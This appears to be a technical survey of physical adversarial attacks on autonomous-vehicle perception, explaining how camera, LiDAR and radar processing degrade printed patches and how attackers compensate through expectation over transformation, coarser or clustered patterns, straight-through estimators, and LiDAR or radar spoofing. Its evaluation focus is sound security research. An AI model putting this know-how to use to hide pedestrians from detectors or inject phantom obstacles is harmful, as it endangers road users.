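# How camera, LiDAR and radar sensing weaken physical adversarial examples, and how attackers compensate

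## What happens between a physical pattern and the model's input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds in its taxonomy of attacks that the altered sample resembles the original, often so closely that a person would see no difference. In much of the early work on images, the attacker computed a faint change to the pixel values, added it to the image file and gave the file to the model. The pixels of such a digital adversarial example reach the model exactly as the attacker set them.

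A physical adversarial example is an object, pattern or signal designed to make a model err after a sensor has measured it. Early cases include printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread a road sign. Many attacks use a patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers a limited area. The patch reaches the model through a camera, a LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) or a radar (which does so with radio waves), and none of these sensors reproduces the attacker's design exactly.

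Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) express the difference between digital and physical attacks as a formula in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks on object detectors. In a digital attack the model receives $x+\delta$, the image plus the attacker's perturbation. In a physical attack it receives $x+T_{P2D}(T_{D2P}(\delta))$, where $T_{D2P}$ turns the digital design into a physical thing and $T_{P2D}$ turns that thing back into data. In practice the two transformations don't cancel out, so the perturbation that reaches the model differs from the one the attacker designed. Faint perturbations spread over a whole image degrade most, because a camera can hardly capture them, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, so physical patterns tend to be bold.

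The formula has two steps, but an evaluator needs three. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, separate these sources of loss:

- Making the object. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on the screen.
- The scene. Distance, viewing angle and creases in cloth change how the pattern looks before any light enters the lens.
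- The sensor. The camera turns the scene into pixels in its own way.

Of the seven earlier patch attacks they compared, most made some allowance for printing and all for the scene. None modelled the camera.

A pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead of a car, carrying a board 35 centimetres wide, printed with a pattern designed to keep a detector from finding the person. Following this example through each sensing chain shows what the sensor does.

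### The camera

Light bounces off the board and some of it enters the lens, which focuses it onto an array of light-sensitive elements. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, trace what follows. The elements cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers put a colour filter array on top. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, each block of two by two elements has one red, one blue and two green filters. Each element therefore records one colour, and the other two values that its pixel will eventually have are simply missing. (Car cameras often use a different layout, with clear elements in place of some coloured ones. The same board can give a car and a phone quite different raw data.)

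A readout circuit then converts the analog measurements into numbers. CMOS sensors often read the array line by line, which is called a rolling shutter, so they capture the top and bottom of the board at slightly different moments. The chip may then correct defective pixels, crop the image, adjust its tones and remove some noise. Many automotive sensors also merge several exposures into one image with a wider range of brightness.

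The sensor outputs a RAW image, which contains its readings before colour and noise processing. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) models this image as a noisy version of an ideal measurement that nobody can access. Because of this noise, two photographs of a motionless board will differ slightly even before processing.

The image signal processor (ISP) makes the colour image. Its best-known step, demosaicing, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, typically from neighbouring pixels. This is less reliable for a pattern whose neighbouring points differ sharply than for a plain coat. The ISP usually also reduces the number of brightness levels, and it may correct colour and tone, smooth out noise, resize the image and compress it with some loss. Smoothing can remove small variations that the attacker printed as well as those from the electronics.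 Software also uses the finished images to set exposure and gain, so a bright sky behind the pedestrian can change the pixel values of the board.

### The LiDAR

A LiDAR brings its own light. Most commercial units emit at 905 nanometres, in the infrared, according to *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), which also describes the basic cycle. The unit registers the direction and firing time of a laser pulse. The pulse hits the board, a portion of the energy comes back, and a photoelectric sensor turns it into an electrical signal. From that signal the electronics work out the arrival time and the intensity of the return, or echo. The distance is

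$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time between firing and arrival. The 2 is there because the light covers the distance twice. For the pedestrian at 30 metres, $t$ is about 200 nanoseconds. An error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres, so small disturbances in timing matter a great deal.

Very little of a printed pattern reaches a LiDAR's output. *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) relates the strength of the echo to how well the surface reflects, among other factors, so the inks matter only insofar as they differ in the infrared. Even an ink that changes the echo's strength doesn't change its travel time, which the LiDAR uses to measure distance. An attacker therefore has more to gain from an object's shape than from its colours.

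After each pulse, the sensor receives a waveform, a curve of intensity over time, and most of the loss happens when the electronics reduce this curve to a point. In the LiDAR model of *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration* (2026), a point exists only if the waveform's peak exceeds a noise threshold, so a weak echo leaves no point. The electronics also clip strong echoes at a saturation level. The pulse width $W$ limits the range resolution to $cW/2$, or 75 centimetres for a 5-nanosecond pulse, so echoes from the board and the body right behind it merge.

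Detectors that count single photons miss any that arrive during a short dead time after each detection. When a return is bright enough, the count therefore stops being proportional to the light, an effect that *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) calls pile-up.

The point cloud, the set of 3D positions that the model receives, keeps the position and height of each peak but loses the shape of the waveform, as *PixSet* (2021) explains. LiDARs discard the rest to save storage, bandwidth and time. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2026) points out that when an attacker floods a LiDAR with laser pulses, the true echo still arrives but is weaker than the attacker's pulses. The peak finder picks one of the attacker's pulses instead, and a pedestrian's real position is lost with the discarded waveform.

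### The radar

Most car radars are FMCW radars, which sweep their frequency and calculate distance from the difference between the frequencies they are sending and receiving. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (Aydogdu, Carvajal and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a 77-gigahertz radar that sweeps across 1 gigahertz in 20 microseconds. Each sweep is called a chirp. If the echo from a pedestrian returns 200 nanoseconds after the signal was sent, the transmitted frequency has risen by 10 megahertz in that time. A mixer circuit combines the outgoing signal with the echo to produce a signal at this difference. For an object twice as far away, the difference would be 20 megahertz.

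A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, then does the rest of the work three times over. Rebut, Ouaknine and colleagues (2021), in *Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning*, set out the usual order:

1. A transform along each chirp separates the difference frequencies and so gives distance.
2. A transform across successive chirps picks up the change of phase from one to the next, which gives the speed towards or away from the radar.
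3. A transform across the receiving antennas uses the small phase differences between them to give the angle.

The result is a map of echo strength over distance, speed and angle. Its cells are coarse. The radar behind the *CARRADA Dataset* (2020) resolves 0.20 metres in distance, 0.42 metres per second in speed and 0.70 degrees in angle. At 30 metres, 0.70 degrees is about 37 centimetres, a little more than the width of the whole board. So the pattern that took all the effort to optimise has no counterpart in this radar's data. The board can at most make a cell or two stronger or weaker. (High-definition radars have finer angles, but nothing near the detail of a print.)

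Many systems reduce the map further to a point cloud, keeping only the peaks that stand out from the noise around them. *A recurrent CNN for online object detection on raw radar frames* (2022) notes that this thresholding and the processing after it lose information, so some detectors work on the fuller map instead. An evaluator has to know which of the two the model receives, since a weakened echo may be missing from the point cloud but still visible in the map.

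### Passive objects and transmitted signals

The board is passive, so it affects the data only through light or radio energy that reaches it from elsewhere. In a transmitted attack, a device sends its own energy into the sensor. The attack is called spoofing if the sensor processes these signals as its own returns. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, covers passive and transmitted attacks on all three sensors.

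With a transmitter, an attacker can control when a signal reaches the sensor. If a laser pulse reaches the LiDAR's receiver 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the LiDAR uses $d = ct/2$ to calculate that there is an object 15 metres away, in the empty road between the car and the pedestrian.

Transmitting a signal directly to the radar also gives the attacker a large power advantage. The radar's own signal has to travel to an object and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance, while the strength of a one-way signal falls only with the square. The two equations that Aydogdu and colleagues give imply that a transmitter with the radar's own power and antenna gain produces a received signal $4\pi d^2/\sigma$ times as strong as the echo from an object at the same distance $d$. Here $\sigma$ is the object's radar cross-section, an area that measures how strongly it reflects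 radar back to the receiver. At 30 metres, with a cross-section of one square metre, the factor is about 11,000.

A LiDAR spoofer has to precisely match the wavelength, pulse width and timing of the LiDAR it targets. Zhang and colleagues find that viewing angle, distance and newer hardware protections all limit what spoofing achieves. The three sources of loss also apply to spoofing, but the accuracy of the transmitting device matters instead of print quality.

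Some attacks fit neither description neatly. A projector that throws a pattern onto a wall emits light, but the camera still records a reflection. A transparent film on the lens is passive, but it alters the camera's image without changing the scene.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the target system, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST defines both terms with respect to the machine-learning system and places a range of gray-box cases between them. In physical attacks, an attacker may also know more about the model than about the sensor, or the reverse. Wei, Wang and colleagues, for example, optimised their patch directly against the target detector but treated the camera as a black box. For radar, the relevant knowledge is the waveform, and an attacker who lacks it can listen to the radar and estimate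 the length and slope of its chirps. The term "black-box" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the model or the sensor.

Black-box attacks also take more work in the physical world. NIST reports that recent methods fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, which is easy when each query is an upload, but a physical query requires a new print and a new photograph. Attackers therefore mostly optimise the pattern on a computer before building the object, often for its average effect over many random distortions (expectation over transformation).

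### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack on a detector is the attack success rate, the share of cases the model handled correctly without the attack and gets wrong with it. Wei, Wang and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP'}{TP}$$

where $TP$ counts the correct detections without the attack and $TP'$ those with it. Say a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians when they carry nothing, and 20 when they carry the board. The rate is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The 20 pedestrians whom the detector missed anyway do not count in the attacker's favour. Now take a worse camera, with which the detector finds only 50 without the board and again 20 with it. The rate drops to 60%, although just as many pedestrians go unseen as before. Both counts have to come from the same sensor in the same conditions, or the number means nothing.

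An attack success rate also needs a control, because a board with any picture on it hides part of a person. In digital tests by Wei, Wang and colleagues, patches of random noise scored 7.3% on the original images and up to 14.9% under simulated camera processing. AdvPatch, a well-known patch from 2019, scored 19.7% on the original images, only 12.4 percentage points more than noise.

Published attack success rates do not all measure the same thing. Lian and colleagues define the rate as one minus the ratio of a chosen metric with the attack to the same metric without it. If the metric is recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), the rate equals $1-TP'/TP$. If it is average precision, which also penalises false detections, the result can be very different. Wei, Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 85.0 without an attack, 21.2 with an older patch called T-SEA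 and 37.7 with their own. On that metric, T-SEA would have a success rate of 75% and their patch 56%. Measured by missed people, their patch has the higher rate, 54.4% against 44.5%, because much of T-SEA's effect on average precision came from making the detector draw surplus boxes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses an even stricter measure, which counts images instead of objects and treats an attack as a failure if a predicted box overlaps the real person even slightly.

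The camera alone appears to affect how often a patch works. Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four smartphones, with one person carrying a patch and another carrying none. The detector, YOLOv5 (a model from 2020), found the person without a patch about equally well on every device. AdvPatch succeeded in 35% of the pictures from the Canon, 20% from the Sony, the Huawei and the Samsung, 10% from the Redmi and none from the iPhone. Each figure comes from only 20 pictures, taken five at a time in four sessions, so one picture changes it by five percentage points and the differences in the middle of the ranking could easily be chance. The gap between seven successes on the Canon and none on the iPhone is less likely to be chance. The camera is the most likely cause, because the researchers used the same print and kept the scene constant.

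## Listing the conditions and optimising across them

Before testing whether the pedestrian's board works on a given camera, an evaluator has to list the conditions that can change how the pattern appears to the detector, with a range for each. The ranges must be specific enough to check, such as "between 10 and 50 metres" rather than "various distances". The list might also include viewing angles up to 40 degrees, daylight and street lighting, a print that comes out slightly too dark, and the two camera models that the car maker installs.

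The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the conditions that a pattern can meet as an infinite set, so any list of them is a selection. A claim that an attack works "in the real world" therefore means little without a list of the conditions it covers.

An attacker needs much the same list of conditions, and optimises the pattern across them. This became standard practice after researchers argued about whether adversarial examples remain effective in the physical world at all.

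### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial images for Inception v3, an image classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and classified the photographs. They made no allowance for the printer or the camera, but they held the phone roughly straight above the page, and software used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the photographs.

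Their "fast" method shifts each pixel by the same amount (at most 16 of 255 levels) in a single step. Their "least-likely class" method takes many small steps towards the class that the model considers least plausible. They compared the two by destruction rate, the share of images that fool the model as files but no longer do as photographs. For 102 randomly chosen images at the full 16 levels, the rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the least-likely class method.

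Their accuracy figures also give attack success rates, calculated as $1-TP'/TP$. The fast method's rate falls only from 57% on files to 54% on photographs of the printouts, while the least-likely class method's falls from 99% to 16%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods depend on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the printer and camera disturb. High confidence on a file is also a poor sign that an effect will survive, since choosing only images that had fooled the model with high confidence raised the least-likely class method's destruction rate to 87.5%.

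A year later, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car sees a sign from changing distances and angles. They perturbed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, an object detector, allowing changes up to about three times as large as the largest in the printing experiment. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those perturbed with an iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%. The perturbation made almost no difference at the longer distance, but YOLO missed most of the clean signs there too, so that comparison rests on fewer than 30 signs. When the researchers drove towards printed signs with a camera on the windscreen, the detector rarely made a mistake.

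In one of Lu and colleagues' results, however, signs perturbed with the fast method to fool a traffic-sign classifier were more effective from further away, probably because that pattern was coarser. A perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance, which need not be the nearest. More importantly, none of these attacks optimised for more than one view. The experiment shows that attacks which ignore distance tend to fail when the distance changes. Lu and colleagues explicitly left open whether an attack could take distance into account.

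In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) included the changing views in the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). They made 1,000 adversarial images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to be classified as a rifle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many sides, and a turtle in two. It labelled a 3D-printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

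This answer was more limited than it seemed. Inception v3 is a classifier, so it doesn't have to find the object first. The simulated camera distance for the printed objects also varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas the stop-sign experiment had tripled the distance.

The same gap appeared with road signs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on stop signs fooled a classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same material, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They suggest this is because the classifier received images cropped to the sign and resized to 32 by 32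 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box, and because the box is never exactly right, the detector receives the pattern shifted and rescaled.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry were among the researchers who wrote that there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), the three reported a pattern that did. They optimised a stop sign over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching real signs, and Faster R-CNN often failed to detect one of their three printed signs, though the changes to the sign had to be drastic. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN with printed signs, again with changes that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to detectors, after its researchers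 found that the original covered too narrow a range of physical conditions for this. These papers showed that physical objects can fool detectors, but the faint, single-view perturbations that began the dispute still work poorly when the camera moves.

### How expectation over transformation works

EOT looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

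Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the answer the attacker wants, and $L$ a loss that gets smaller as the model comes closer to giving that answer. $T$ is the attacker's list of distortions with their ranges, and $t$ is one random draw from it, for instance a rotation of 12 degrees, a size of 80% and slightly too little light. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all such draws. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the software estimates it again and again from small samples:

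1. It draws a number of distortions $t_1, \dots, t_N$.
2. It applies each one to the object with the current pattern, runs the model and computes the loss.
3. For each distortion it computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change at every point of the pattern.
4. It averages the $N$ gradients, moves the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clips any colour value that has left the permitted range.

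Then it starts again with new draws. The averaging in step 4 makes the pattern robust. If making a spot darker helps at 12 degrees and hurts equally at −12 degrees, the two gradients cancel and the spot stays as it is. Only changes that help on average across the draws accumulate. Athalye and colleagues used 40 draws per step for their 3D objects. Computing new views was slow, so they reused up to 80% of the draws in the next step.

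Step 3 is the hardest, because the gradient has to pass backwards through the model and then through $t$. So $t$ must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the pattern must produce a small, computable change in the image. Rotation, scaling and brightness pose no problem, since each has the form $t(x) = Ax + b$ and the software only has to multiply the gradient by the transpose of $A$. The same holds for a simple rendering of a 3D object, where every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface plus a constant. Rounding to whole brightness levels does pose a problem, because a tiny change in the pattern usually changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the optimiser can't use it to improve the pattern. A real printer and camera are also a problem, because they come with no formula to differentiate.

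Attackers have two ways around this. One is to replace the device with a differentiable sensor model, such as a learned camera model or simulated LiDAR rays. The other is a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss from the device's real output but computes the gradient as if the device had left its input unchanged. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) applied this estimator to a real printer and an iPhone, repeating the 2016 printing experiment. Ordinary attacks failed after printing. With the estimator, changing pixel values by at most 16 levels reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographs to zero in many cases. The same images were weak attacks as digital files, so an evaluator who tested only the files would have wrongly dismissed the attack.

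### Average case and worst case

EOT optimises an average, and a good average can hide failures. Suppose an attacker compares two patterns at three distances by their fooling margin, which is the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The model is fooled when the margin is positive.

| | Near | Middle | Far | Mean | Worst | Mean with margins capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
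| Pattern A | +4 | −1 | −1 | +0.67 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Pattern B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

An optimiser that maximises the mean margin picks A, which works at only one of the three distances, over B, which works at all three. A's margin of +4 at that one distance outweighs its two failures, even though the model is no more fooled at +4 than at +0.5. Capping the margin at 0.5 lowers A's mean to (0.5 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.5, and the optimiser then picks B.

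How much this affects plain EOT depends on the loss. Athalye and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the attacker's target class, which has much the same effect as a soft cap. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the logarithm by about 0.1, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 increases it by 2.3, so the optimiser gains far more by improving the conditions where the attack is failing.

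Worst-case optimisation also selects B, because it compares only the patterns' lowest margins. But a single condition in which every pattern fails can spoil the result. Suppose thick fog is added as a fourth condition, in which B scores −3, and a new pattern C scores −1 in all four. Worst-case optimisation now selects C, which never works, over B, which works in three of the four conditions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, found a compromise between the two. They give each kind of distortion $i$ a weight $w_i$ and solve

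$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert w - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\right\rVert^2$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss under distortion $i$ and the $K$ weights are non-negative and add up to one. The inner maximisation shifts weight to whichever distortions the attack is handling worst. The second term penalises unequal weights. With a very large $\gamma$ all weights stay at $1/K$, which is EOT, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the problem becomes the pure worst case.

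They tested this on small digital images in six versions: unchanged, flipped in two directions, brightened, gamma-corrected and cropped. Across four classifiers, the equal-weight attack fooled the classifier on 85% to 91% of all versions, but it fooled it on all six versions of an image only 56% to 72% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised the second figure to between 60% and 77%, and the first by about one percentage point. This gain is modest, and it was measured on digital files rather than photographs. When Lu and colleagues tried both approaches on their stop signs, minimising the mean detection score worked slightly better than minimising the maximum.

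The gap between the two success rates matters more to an evaluator than the choice of optimiser. An attack can average 87% success and still fail under at least one listed condition for nearly half of all objects, so the evaluator needs the rate for each condition.

### Where the list goes wrong

A comparison with *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of adversarial patches, shows that the lists of conditions researchers use have changed little since 2017. The ranges in these lists don't match the real sensor. Brightness and noise are on a scale from 0 to 1.

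| Distortion | Athalye and colleagues, flat images | Athalye and colleagues, printed objects | *Vision Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | any | ±20° |
| Size or distance | size 90–140% | distance 2.5–3.0 | size 25–125% |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | ±0.15, and × 0.5–2.0 | ±0.1 |
| Contrast or colour | none | each colour ±0.15, and × 0.7–1.3 | contrast × 0.8–1.2 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 | 0.1 |

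These scale ranges are easier to interpret as distances. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if 100% corresponds to 20 metres, 25–125% covers 16 to 80 metres, while 90–140% covers only about 14 to 22 metres. None of the three lists includes motion blur or compression.

Even a range that looks right can misrepresent the real thing. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, among them road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They compared the results with a common shortcut, in which software warps the flat patch to suit the viewpoint and pastes it into an image. For views from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 60%. The real patch managed 0.2%. Beyond 3 metres and nearly head-on, the shortcut erred in the other direction,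 with 14% against a real 25%. Over all photographs the two rates were 52% and 45%, which looks like decent agreement and is mostly errors cancelling out. (The steep angle can't be the whole explanation, since between 1 and 3 metres the real patch succeeded in 67% of views from beyond 45 degrees. The groups may simply contain different objects.)

Yuan and Zhang also varied the EOT list and tested the patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Patches optimised without EOT hardly worked away from the original view. Geometric distortions alone recovered most of EOT's benefit, while blur, noise, compression and reduced resolution did almost nothing without them. The camera's own effects may still matter outside this test. The test images came from a renderer that doesn't reproduce a particular camera's processing, so preparing for that processing had little chance to help.

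**Conditions that occur together are drawn separately.** Athalye and colleagues draw each parameter independently, which is the easy way to program it. Suppose one photograph in ten is dark and one in ten has strong motion blur. Independent draws combine the two in one photograph in a hundred. But a camera that lengthens its exposure in the dark produces most of its blur there, so the real share may be close to one in ten. The attacker has then hardly prepared for a common situation. Evaluators can make the same mistake by multiplying success rates. If an attack survives darkness in 80% of cases and blur in 80%, multiplying gives 64% for both, but the true figure could be anything from 60% to 80%.

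Attackers who photograph an object under real conditions do not have to choose which distortions to combine, because the photographs capture conditions as they occur together. In their survey of physical attacks, Wei and colleagues count this direct capture of physical variation as an advantage of the stop-sign stickers. However, every object needs a new set of photographs. For simulated distortions, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) notes that the combination affects robustness but that no algorithm finds the best one for a given attack.

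Optimising over too wide a range of conditions can weaken an attack, because the same limited printed area has to work under all of them. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider set of distortions generally requires a more visible perturbation, and that no perturbation can survive some distortions, such as replacing every pixel with a random value. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) studies this trade-off for patches that vary in position, size and rotation. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, going from strong to very strong distortions brought no consistent gain, though performance levelled off rather than collapsing. If an evaluator optimises a board for every distance from 5 to 100 metres and finds it weak, that does not show the camera is safe, because an attacker at a particular crossing may need the board to work only between 15 and 40 metres.

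An adversarial pattern may work only under the conditions used to optimise it, so a test that repeats those conditions can overstate its effectiveness. Lu and colleagues altered images of a face to hide it from a face detector. With a small perturbation, the detector missed the face in all 60 frames used for the optimisation but found it in 16 of 20 frames from a held-back video. With a large perturbation, it found the face in one of those 20 frames.

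New frames or new random draws are the mildest form of held-out test, because they come from the same ranges as the old ones. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) goes further by optimising patches over one range of poses and testing them over the full range of motion, up to ±180 degrees, with 320 images for each pose. This can reveal where the effect ends. A third kind of test uses distortions that were never on the list, and for a physical attack the obvious one is to build the object and photograph it. (How many photographs that takes is a question for the testing stage.)

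The stop signs designed by Lu and colleagues show how much can depend on that last step. Faster R-CNN missed the first of their three signs in all 25 held-out frames into which it was digitally pasted. Once they had printed it and stuck it to a real sign, the detector found it in 121 of 185 frames, a slightly higher rate than for an ordinary stop sign nearby (109 of 187). The third and most heavily altered sign kept part of its effect: the detector found it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign.

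## Lens, distance, exposure and motion effects in cameras

A printed pattern can lose its effect in a photograph simply because too few pixels cover it. If a camera has a focal length of $F$ pixels, an object of width $X$ at distance $Z$ spans

$$s = \frac{FX}{Z}$$

pixels. For a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a patch 0.5 metres wide spans 70 pixels at 10 metres and 17.5 at 40 metres. A detail 2 centimetres wide spans 1.4 pixels at 20 metres. The pedestrian's 35-centimetre board, seen from 30 metres, is about 16 pixels wide.

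$F$ is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one sensor element. The car camera that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* has a 12-millimetre lens and 1,928 columns of elements across 5.78 millimetres, so $F$ is about 4,000. On that camera, the patch at 40 metres spans 50 pixels instead of 17.5. A claim that a patch works "up to 40 metres" is therefore hard to use without the camera's focal length in pixels. Many detectors also shrink the image first, and reducing 1,928 columns to 640 leaves the patch with a third of its width in pixels.

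### Fine detail and moiré

A camera can record alternating light and dark stripes reliably only if each stripe is wider than one pixel. The limit is stricter for colour. Only every second column in a Bayer pattern has red filters, so red stripes must be wider than two pixels. The 2-centimetre details at 20 metres fall between these limits, so the camera may record their brightness but has to estimate part of their colour.

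Details below the limit usually merge into an average colour, but details that repeat regularly can interact with the grid of sensor elements and produce broad false bands, an effect known as moiré. If stripes repeat every 1.1 pixels, each pixel samples a slightly different point in the cycle, and the sequence starts again after 11 pixels, so the image shows bands that repeat every 11 pixels. With the 1,400-pixel camera at 20 metres, the stripes on the object would be 1.6 centimetres apart. The same stripes would produce bands twice as wide at 21 metres and no bands at 22 metres.

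These bands are faint because each pixel averages over nearly a whole cycle, which leaves only about 10% of the contrast. Colour bands are much stronger. Stripes that repeat every 2.2 pixels produce them in the red elements and keep about 70% of the contrast, because each element covers less than half a cycle.

Kühr and colleagues describe an attack by Niu and colleagues that uses moiré to disturb object classification. Because a metre of movement can change the moiré bands completely, such an attack suits a fixed camera better than one on an approaching car. A filter that slightly blurs the image before it reaches the sensor weakens moiré.

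### Focus, distortion, noise and brightness

When a lens is out of focus, each point of the scene becomes a disc on the sensor. For a lens opening of diameter $A$, focused at distance $d_f$, the disc for a point at distance $d$ has a diameter of roughly

$$b \approx AF\left|\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{d_f}\right|$$

pixels. Take an opening of 2.1 millimetres and $F$ = 1,400. If the camera focuses on the far distance, the disc for a patch at 10 metres is only 0.3 pixels wide. If it focuses by mistake on something half a metre away, a patch at 20 metres blurs over nearly 6 pixels, which erases its 2-centimetre details. Defocus therefore matters little for a correctly focused wide-angle car camera, but a lot for one with a focusing fault.

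Lens distortion moves the pattern without averaging it. Wide-angle lenses typically compress the image towards the edges. With moderate distortion, a patch that would span 70 pixels halfway to the edge may measure about 60 by 66 pixels. An attacker can include this change of shape in EOT, so distortion alone is weak protection.

Sensor noise affects small details most. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Averaging over $n$ pixels reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. A 10-centimetre block at 20 metres covers 49 pixels, so its average colour is seven times less noisy than a single pixel. A 2-centimetre detail at the same distance covers about two pixels, so averaging reduces its noise by a factor of only about 1.4.

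Wrong exposure can remove even a coarse pattern. Suppose two printed greys produce readings of 140 and 200 on a scale that ends at 255. Doubling the exposure pushes both to 255, and no later processing can tell them apart. A tenth of the exposure gives 14 and 20, a difference that noise can hide. Attackers can cause overexposure by shining strong light into the lens, which typically blinds the camera instead of producing a particular wrong answer. Kühr and colleagues show on a hardware testbed that high dynamic range imaging can reduce this blinding. However, the same wide range of brightness may also preserve an adversarial pattern in harsh sunlight.

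### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, a moving object smears across

$$m = \frac{Fvt_e}{Z}$$

pixels, where $v$ is its sideways speed and $t_e$ the exposure time. At 10 metres per second and 10 milliseconds, an object 20 metres away moves 10 centimetres, or 7 pixels. The smear averages the pattern in the direction of motion only. Vertical stripes that repeat every 7 pixels disappear completely, while horizontal stripes survive except at their ends. Doubling the stripe width, so that the pattern repeats every 14 pixels, leaves about 64% of the contrast.

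Driving straight towards a patch causes much less blur. A car at 20 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, so a patch 20 metres ahead grows by 1% in the image. If the patch is 3 metres to the side, it also shifts by about 2 pixels. An evaluator who tests only with pedestrians crossing the road may therefore overestimate how much blur protects against a roadside sign.

Shortening the exposure reduces motion blur proportionally. This helps the system detect ordinary pedestrians, but it can also help the attacker by making the adversarial pattern sharper.

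### How attackers prepare for distance and blur

The most direct way to compensate for distance is to use a larger patch, but the size soon becomes impractical. To span 70 pixels at 40 metres, a patch has to be 2 metres wide, with 16 times the area of a half-metre patch.

Making the pattern coarser without enlarging the patch gives the attacker fewer squares to colour. A half-metre patch of 2-centimetre squares has 625 squares. If each square must span at least 2 pixels at 40 metres, it has to be at least 5.7 centimetres wide, and only about 8 by 8 squares fit. People also notice such large blocks more easily.

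Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, attribute the loss at a distance to colour mixing, which occurs both when a pixel covers several colours and when software resizes the image. A common countermeasure is to penalise total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring points of the patch. This favours smooth patterns, but they tend to be soft gradients. Bagley and colleagues instead produce flat areas with sharp edges:

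1. At each step, the software groups points that are close together and similar in colour into superpixels.
2. It gives every superpixel its average colour and applies the random distortions of EOT.
3. It runs the detector and passes the gradient back through the grouping, so the optimiser can change the boundaries as well as the colours.

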